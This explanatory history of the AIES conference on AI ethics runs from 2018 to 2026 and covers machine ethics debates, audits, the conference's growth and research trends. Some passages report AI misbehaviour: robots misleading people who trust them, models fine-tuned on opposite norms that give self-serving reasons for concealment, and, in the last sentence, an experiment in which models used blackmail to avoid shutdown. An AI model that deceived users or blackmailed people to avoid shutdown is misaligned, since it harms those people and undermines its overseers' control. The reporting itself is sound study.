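The first evening's topic was the arrival and consequences of superhuman intelligence, though the programme also listed bias, regulation and displaced workers. The speakers, who filled the auditorium, were Boddington, Furman, the AI researcher Peter Stone and Wendell Wallach, who had helped provide the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" used at the 2005 symposium.

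Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT gave the first invited talk, on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The groups differ in size, age, gender and other ways. Three million people had made 40 million decisions. Countries clustered by their preferences, which correlated with their institutions and cultures. Kuipers and Mattei, whose retrospective appears in the issue covered by AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), wrote that the researchers meant to describe attitudes, not settle what is right, but that readers kept taking the results as guidance. This was partly understandable, since the talk's title referred to a "path to universal machine ethics".

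Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thought that dilemmas arise in ordinary driving as well as in crashes. For example, a car that moves over to give a cyclist room also moves closer to oncoming traffic. Lin argued that good values can conflict in such cases and there may be no right answer, so giving a machine good values does not settle what it should do.

Richard Freeman, a Harvard economist, took up the subject that Hibbard had accused the 2005 symposium of ignoring. David Abel, who had co-written the Phoenix paper on reinforcement learning, was in the audience and summarised the argument in *AAAI 2018 Notes* (Abel, 2018). Earlier fears about automation had not come true, and even if machines did everything better than people, people could still work at whatever they were least bad at. This does not determine their pay, however. Once a robot can do a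 job, its cost limits the wage, and the income goes to whoever owns the robot. Freeman therefore worried more about distribution than about a shortage of jobs, and wanted workers to own a share of the capital.

Furman replied that AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs, and that wages would adjust. He feared that rapid change would drive people out of the workforce. Kuipers asked whether the aim should be a good society rather than the cheapest way to get work done, but nobody answered him.

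The range of subjects had widened since the workshops. In Austin, the speaker from the University of Liverpool had identified two concerns: how society should deploy AI and how to make AI behave ethically. The 2016 call, which the Future of Life Institute posted, began with the future of AI, its promise and threat to humanity, and ways to ensure moral behaviour. The 2018 call still listed human-level AI and the control of AI among its 12 topics, along with fairness, transparency, the workforce and law. The conference had one session on bias and fairness and two on law.

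Machine ethics in the 2005 sense had become a small part of the program. One session was named for it, but three of the four papers there dealt with the rights of robots, their moral status and patients' trust in medical AI. A paper on Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents was in a law session. Elsewhere in the program, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield warned about robots like the ones Winfield's group had built in Bristol. They imagined a robot watching someone guess which of three cups hides a ball. To help, the robot has to know when the player is about to choose the wrong cup. If the robot is competing with the player, it can use the same knowledge, and the player's trust, to mislead them.

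### Hooker and Kim's case against intuition

In the fourth paper of the machine ethics session, Hooker and Kim of Carnegie Mellon University directly criticized the Andersons' approach, in which machines still learned their principles from cases that ethicists had judged. Hooker and Kim wanted to do without those judgements.

They wrote that an intuition is not an argument, and experiments show that people's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details. Engineers build self-driving cars partly because human drivers make mistakes, so it would be odd to copy human moral judgement into the car. The method also cannot help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would not let machines choose in such cases, but a machine in the middle of a dilemma may have no neutral option, since doing nothing is also a choice.

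Hooker and Kim started from the reasons for an action. They wrote each action as a rule: if these reasons apply, do this. Suppose a shopper wants a new watch, sees that she could get away with stealing one, and takes it. If those reasons justify the theft for her, they justify it for everyone in her position. But if everyone in her position stole, the shop would lock up its watches and she could no longer get away with it. Her reasons would defeat themselves. Formally, an agent *a* may act on reasons C to do A only if

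◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

C(a) means that the reasons apply to *a*, and A(a) that *a* performs the action. The last part means that everyone to whom the reasons apply acts on them. P stands for "it is physically possible that", and ◇ for "*a* can rationally believe that". The shopper fails because she cannot rationally believe that her theft would still be possible if everyone did the same.

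One way to cheat the test is to describe the reasons very narrowly. An ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with his boss might turn on the siren, reasoning that few drivers will ever be late for such a meeting in such heavy traffic, so even if they all did the same, no one would crack down. Hooker and Kim prevent this by requiring the most general description that is still true of his reasoning. If he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that being on time matters to him, and a rule that broad fails the test.

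They added a second and a third test. The second forbids actions that interfere with other people's coherent plans. If someone plans to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling her back from an empty road violates her autonomy, but pulling her out of a car's path does not, because her plan does not include crossing in front of a car. The third test requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass the first two, one that it can rationally believe will do the most good.

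Hooker and Kim then turned to one of the Andersons' own cases, in which a patient declines to take a drug on time and the delay causes only a little discomfort. The Andersons' ethicists said that the machine that reminded her should not tell the supervisor, because telling would violate her autonomy. In scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, telling gets (0, +1, −2) and keeping quiet gets (0, −1, +2). Hooker and Kim objected that telling the supervisor does not stop the patient from doing anything, and that any preference she has for secrecy does not count as a plan. They also assumed that telling does more good, so their tests favour telling, the opposite of the Andersons' answer.

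They also considered a version in which a patient loses some privilege if the machine reports her. The machine may then report only patients who agreed to this beforehand. Without a patient's agreement, a report could block one of her coherent plans. Once she has agreed, she can coherently plan to use the privilege only on days when she takes the drug, so a report never blocks a coherent plan of hers.

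### What the Andersons could answer

The Andersons could begin by replying that Hooker and Kim had mistaken their method. Hooker and Kim imagined a company that lies in court to get an innocent manager jailed and so raise its share price. They argued that if each of 10,000 shareholders gained one point of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the gain, while −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. But the Andersons' learned principles don't add up scores, and one of MedEthEx's rules upheld a patient's fully autonomous refusal no matter how much benefit the patient lost. A similar rule could protect the manager regardless of the number of shareholders, provided the scale measured how badly an action violates a duty and not how many people it affects.

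They could also defend expertise in ethics. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, had already insisted that ethics takes much study and experience. Hooker and Kim cited a review as evidence that ethicists' intuitions are no better than anyone else's. But the review, as they conceded in a footnote, compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour, and beliefs may be correct even when the people who hold them don't act on them.

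The most serious reply is that the definitions reintroduce intuition. After Kim's talk, an audience member objected that choosing a rule-based ethics was itself an intuition, one the questioner did not share. Kim answered that any intuitions he had were only mathematical. That may be true of the first test, but it is much less convincing for autonomy, because Hooker and Kim left "interference" undefined and had people identify the real reasons behind an action. They called these matters of fact. Yet the drug case depends on whether a patient's wish for privacy counts for anything, and many people will feel that a machine wrongs her by reporting a skipped painkiller. Without such reactions, it's hard to see how anyone would notice that a definition of autonomy was too narrow.

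The approach still has an advantage over learning from verdicts, since a machine can explain its action by citing the reasons behind the rule. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) extended the criticism to value alignment. "Values" can mean what people happen to prefer or principles they can defend, and people come to know the two in different ways. A machine that watches how people behave learns about their preferences.

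### A prize for a paper on rhetoric

Two very different papers shared the best paper award. In one, Katia Sycara and her colleagues wanted to show why a game-playing program makes a given move. They hid one object at a time from the program, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, and measured how far its estimate of future reward fell. A large drop meant that the object mattered to the choice. The method shows these differences to the user as a picture.

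The other winner was Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, about describing AI development as a race between nations or companies. Their conceptual analysis separated the dangers of talking about a race, of running one and of somebody winning it. Race rhetoric alone can crowd out public debate and start a race where none existed. A real race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely, and a victory could concentrate power among people who abuse it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that researchers should promote other narratives, such as cooperation on safety and AI for the common good, and urge policymakers to adopt them.

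Separating talk of a race from the race itself is useful because it shows that politicians can do harm before any race exists. The proposed remedy of telling a better story is weaker, because it will not remove the incentive to race if rivals gain by being first. The paper also offered only an argument about the effects of such talk and did not measure them.

The other speakers in that session disagreed about what institutions could do. Olivia Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an informal international organisation to coordinate national policies. Wallach and Marchant thought that governments could not keep up with the technology, and preferred "soft law", meaning standards and codes that nobody can enforce in court, with a committee to coordinate them. When asked how anyone would make companies comply, Marchant admitted that this was soft law's flaw. Matthijs Maas argued that accidents in complex,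 fast-moving systems are inevitable, so regulators should rely neither on automatic fail-safes nor on a human supervisor alone. He also warned that a global regulator would lose its legitimacy if it made an early mistake.

Alex London and David Danks made the more concrete proposal that regulators approve self-driving cars in stages, as they do new drugs. Ordinary safety standards test a product under conditions that regulators can list in advance, but nobody can yet list all the conditions that matter for a driverless car, or define exactly what driving safely means. Regulators face much the same problem with drugs. London and Danks suggested early, transitional and confirmatory trials for cars, and a car that did badly could be sent back a stage. The drawback is that some of the testing has to happen on public roads, where people could get hurt.

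## How the conference changed from 2019 to 2026

The second AIES met in Honolulu on 26–28 January 2019, again alongside AAAI's main conference. Machine ethics still featured prominently in the printed programme. Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who had argued for provably ethical robots in 2005, each co-wrote a paper, one on virtuous machines and the other on what an agent needs to follow norms. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game, co-wrote two papers on alignment. His former co-author Anca Dragan gave an invited talk on robots and people working out the robot's objective together.

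The best paper award went to Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer for work on how machines can fit in with human conventions. A car that learns to drive by practising with copies of itself might settle on keeping left, which would fail in a country where everyone keeps right. Peysakhovich and Lerer supplemented the practice with a few observations of the group the machine would join, which steers the learning towards the convention already in use.

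The best student paper was about the companies that sell AI.

### Testing the same products twice

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the products on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they named the companies. All three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women.

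In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini examined whether the publicity had changed anything. In August 2018, they ran the same photographs through the companies' updated products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
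| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Every company in the first audit had improved a lot, and the two newly audited companies performed about as well as the others had in the first audit. Amazon's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The study's design doesn't quite establish that publicly naming companies leads them to improve their products. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products earlier, so they may have been improving too. The other three companies also knew which photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their products to them. Still, ordinary progress is a poor explanation for the drop of 30 percentage points in Megvii's error rate when Amazon, which had plenty of engineers, still had an error rate of 31%.

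Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a database, which is what police use such software for. That is true, and the audit did not test matching directly. But if a product fails on one group at guessing gender, which seems easier, customers have good reason to ask for figures on matching.

The 2019 conference gave a prize to a paper that embarrassed IBM and Amazon, both of which were sponsors. That is some evidence that company money doesn't affect a meeting on AI ethics, though one prize can't settle the question.

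### A conference of its own

The 2020 meeting, in New York that February, was the last held alongside AAAI's main conference. AAAI first listed the next one for Vancouver on 8–9 February 2021, but it took place online on 19–21 May, according to AIES's *4th AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. The pandemic had also moved AAAI's main conference online, and seems to have prompted the split. AIES never returned to its winter dates. It met in Oxford in August 2022 and Montreal in August 2023, and has met in October since then, in San Jose, Madrid and Malmö.

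ACM published the proceedings of the first six conferences, and AAAI Press took over with the seventh, in 2024, so the series in AAAI's *Archives* begins at volume 7. ACM's special interest group still helped pay for the student programme in 2025, so the partnership outlasted the publishing arrangement.

In its programme guide for Madrid, AIES gives figures for every year up to 2025. The share accepted follows from them.

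| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted | Programme committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 |

(The guide's own text puts the 2018 papers at 57, and the programme printed that year lists 60, so the early figures are good to within a few papers.)

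For six years the conference barely grew, and it received fewer submissions in 2023 than in 2021. Submissions then doubled in a year and rose by another 60% the year after. The timing fits the spread of chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), and a great many of the Madrid titles mention LLMs, though the only explanation in the guide is the growing importance of the subject. The conference accepted a smaller share of papers in 2023 than it did in Madrid, although the Madrid chairs called their selection the most competitive so far.

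The committee grew even faster than the number of submissions, from almost four submissions per member in 2018 to about one in 2025. A larger committee can read more carefully, but it is harder to hold 690 people from computer science, law and philosophy to one standard.

There are no comparable figures for 2026. Judging by the fourth issue of the proceedings, which AAAI (2026) published the day before the meeting opened, the main papers fill parts of at least four issues. The Madrid papers filled three. That suggests further growth, but issues vary in length.

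The rules for authors also changed. In 2018 the organisers asked for six-page papers that took a "scientific approach", and reviewers could see who had written them. By 2026 authors had ten pages, and reviewers did not see their names. The organisers welcomed participatory and critical work alongside technical and empirical papers. Authors could add a statement about their own social position or about harm the research might do. They could use a language model to polish their own text, but could not submit text that a model had written, except as material for an experiment.

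### From ethical systems to the people who control them

AIES listed 12 topics in the call for its first conference. Eight were about what AI systems should be like: how to build ethical ones, align their values, have them make moral decisions, explain them, make them fair, design them responsibly, reach human-level AI and control it. The other four were social good, the workforce, law and AI's impact on society.

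The organisers of the Malmö meeting wrote in AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* that AI systems had stopped being experiments and become "infrastructural components shaping governance, labor, knowledge production, and social relations". In their view, the effects of such systems increasingly come from scale and from how institutions come to depend on them, rather than from technical choices alone.

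Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide which claims to investigate. If the model is biased, an engineer may be able to fix it. But the engineer can't decide whether a claimant may appeal, whether the office can change supplier, or who pays for a wrongly stopped benefit. Those matters depend on contracts, budgets and law, and they remain even if the model is as fair as possible.

The 2026 list has 30 entries under five headings, with one entry printed twice. Only nine fall under the heading for systems, values and design. The other four headings cover topics such as redress after deployment, the surveillance of workers, AI in the courts, harm to the climate, Indigenous perspectives, and people's refusal to use AI.

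However, the conference has dropped very little from its 2018 list of topics, and new topics have joined machine ethics more than they have replaced it. Value alignment, moral decision-making, fairness and explanation are all still there. Control is also there, now together with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Only human-level AI has no obvious successor.

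Part of this may reflect who wrote the call. Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson of Umeå University, the general chairs in 2026, had co-written a paper for Madrid called "AI Policy for Whom? Reclaiming Governance from Capitalist Capture". But the interest in power is older than their term. The 2021 call opened with the power that society had given to people and systems that collect data, and dblp's *AIES 2021* lists a panel on the power of online platforms.

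Session titles are a further check, though a weaker one than they first appear. Count a session as being about systems if its title names something that a system is or does, or a way to build or test one, and as being about society otherwise. On that rule, five of the nine sessions of talks in 2019 were about systems:

- algorithmic fairness
- norms and explanations
- artificial agency
- autonomy and lethality
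- social science models for AI

The 2025 conference had 11 paper and discussion sessions, and three of them qualify: "Mitigating Bias", "Alignment with Whom?" and a session on evaluating language models against patient autonomy and human rights. The others covered subjects such as power, vulnerability, the workplace and the "relational self".

Some of these sessions could be classified either way. Also counting the 2025 sessions on datasets, risk management and stereotypes in language models would give six of 11, and the difference from 2019 would disappear. Counting a single word takes less judgement. "Power" appears in none of the 2019 session titles, one of the 11 from 2025, and three of the ten listed for Malmö in *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026).

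The clearest change was in the attention given to work. The first conference had Freeman's invited lecture on jobs, but none of the papers selected for talks were on that subject. The Madrid conference had a session on AI in the workplace, and the Malmö conference had one on work and education, as well as a discussion of power and justice at work. A poster in Madrid reported experimental evidence that people with an AI manager accept lower pay without losing motivation. Hibbard had complained in 2005 that the symposium ignored unemployment. Twenty years later the conference covered work, though it gave at least as much attention to who runs the workplace as to unemployment.

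### Teaching a model right and wrong from Reddit

In Malmö in 2026, researchers returned to the 2005 question of how to get a machine to act on ethical principles, this time with far more data. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when developers train a language model on a large collection of everyday moral rules and then give it a dilemma.

The rules came from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset built from Reddit communities, including one where people ask strangers to judge whether they behaved badly. The researchers kept the fairness and cheating rules that more than 75% of annotators agreed on, and used 2,894 records for training. A second language model expanded each short situation into a scenario of about 250 words. It also wrote an opposite, mostly self-serving version of each rule.

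The researchers then fine-tuned three models of modest size, LLaMA, Qwen and Pixtral, which means they trained the finished models further on narrower material. They trained one variant of each model on the rules and another on the rules' opposites, then compared both with the original.

They wrote 100 dilemmas of two kinds. In one, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner, such as debts or an addiction, and must reveal or conceal it. In the other, a system in a personnel department finds that an unqualified person got a post through favouritism. It can process the decision silently or leak the facts to the losing candidate. The model had to choose an action and give its reason. Two researchers sorted a sample of the reasons into types without knowing which variant had produced each one.

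When the original LLaMA had no special instructions, 40% of its answers cited safety rules and another 40% cited moral principles. In the variant trained on the opposites, 85% of answers gave self-interested reasons, such as that the truth would damage a reputation. Pixtral shifted in the same direction, to about 65%, but often produced nonsense. Qwen changed less, with about 70% of its reasons still moral after training on the opposites.

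Instructions mattered as much as training. When the researchers told the models to value honesty and fairness, every LLaMA variant gave moral reasons in every answer, including the one trained on the opposite values. The original model, which they had not trained further, gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time when they gave it the opposite instruction.

Each model's sample had 180 answers across nine conditions, or 20 per condition, so 85% is 17 answers out of 20. Twenty answers are enough to show a large shift but too few to support fine comparisons.

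A larger automated test used 1,819 held-out cases per variant. Two other language models marked an answer as sound if it agreed with the dataset's rule and its action matched its stated principle. LLaMA's score fell from 90.3% to 18.9% after training on the opposites, as expected, since the training rewarded those answers. The score also fell, to 67.4%, after training on the good rules. The two marking models agreed only weakly, however, on whether actions matched principles.

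The effect of the bad training on the models' conduct is less clear than the paper suggests. Nguyen and colleagues describe keeping the secret as the safe choice when they set up the dilemmas, but treat concealment as the failure when they report the results. In the examples they print, the concealing option is an outright lie, which makes the second description easier to accept. Still, the study provides much better evidence that the models' reasons changed than that their actions got worse.

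One model wrote all the opposite rules, and those scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the others, with a vocabulary almost four times as large. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned a cynical writing style along with, or instead of, a cynical principle. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the experiment with bad advice that people really wrote.

In 2005, MedEthEx learned from four cases that an ethicist had judged, and critics objected to relying on an expert's intuitions. Social Chemistry has thousands of cases and relies on the intuitions of strangers online. More data makes the result less dependent on one person, but it doesn't answer Hooker and Kim's objection that an intuition is not an argument.

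The other change is that systems now offer explanations for their answers. Marcello Guarini's small network could sort cases of killing and letting die but could not give an argument for its verdicts. A language model can always produce an argument, though the argument may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Nguyen and colleagues accept this, but reply that people hold one another to account in the same way, by judging the explanation offered and not the hidden process behind it. That seems right for deciding whether an explanation is acceptable, but it helps less with predicting what the model will do next.

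Developers now face this choice on a much larger scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organised the guidance for the company's models under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The logical approach also continues. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) covered a tutorial on formal ethical agents and robots that December.

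### Whose concerns get left out

Some strong criticism of AI ethics has come from speakers at its own conferences. In Honolulu, the law professor Ryan Calo argued that even the words "ethics" and "governance" subtly favour a smaller role for government, because they make AI policy sound like something other than law.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues made a different complaint in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022). They annotated four years of papers from AIES and from FAccT, ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They recorded whether each paper dealt with a concrete use of AI or with people's experience of it, how far it considered groups that AI harms or threatens, and whether it named those groups. They concluded that the papers' aims were often commendable but that their attention to marginalised groups remained shallow.

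A paper can help people without naming them, though *Actionable Auditing* shows the limit of this. A better method for detecting unfair errors works for whichever group suffers them, and some of the people whom a system harms belong to no group that the data records. A Madrid paper studied fairness when the group labels are unknown. But in *Actionable Auditing*, Amazon's product was wrong on 8.7% of all the faces and 31.4% of the faces of darker-skinned women. The overall rate sounds tolerable, and only someone who thought to check darker-skinned women separately would have found the higher one.

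Later conferences look different. One session in Madrid had papers on algorithmic harm to disabled people, on prejudice against them in Western and Indian language models, and on what people who stutter want from those who collect recordings of their speech. The organizers' 2026 call for papers invited perspectives from the Global South. It also invited work grounded in real deployments, which is close to what Birhane and colleagues had recommended.

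Titles can't show whether the work is also less shallow. Some of the critics remained unconvinced. In Madrid, Sourojit Ghosh and Kyra Wilson presented a review of ten years of research on AI bias, and criticized "Narrow [Gender-Centric] Conceptions" of the problem in its title. Evani Radiya-Dixit and Angèle Christin asked in their title whether "Global South" had become a new name for old stereotypes. Every in-person meeting so far has been in the United States, Canada or Europe, which is an obstacle for anyone who needs a visa and a long flight to attend.

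### Safety and ethics

People who work on AI safety, meaning the dangers of very capable systems that escape control or deceive their makers, often seem separate from those who study bias and accountability. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) tried to measure this separation using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one group or the other, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

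This is good evidence of a divide, but not of hostility or even ignorance. Researchers in any two specialities mostly write with their own colleagues. If the camps were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would still be between members of the same camp, so 80% is high but not total. Co-authorship also doesn't show what people read.

AIES began with ties to both fields. The Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative sponsored its first two meetings, and Stuart Russell, a prominent advocate of research on controlling AI, sat on the 2019 programme committee. In Malmö, none of the ten session titles mentioned alignment or control, although the call had invited papers on alignment, control and human oversight, and one discussion covered oversight. Some papers still use both literatures. *Follow the Norm* draws on work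 about the accountability of public officials and on an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down.
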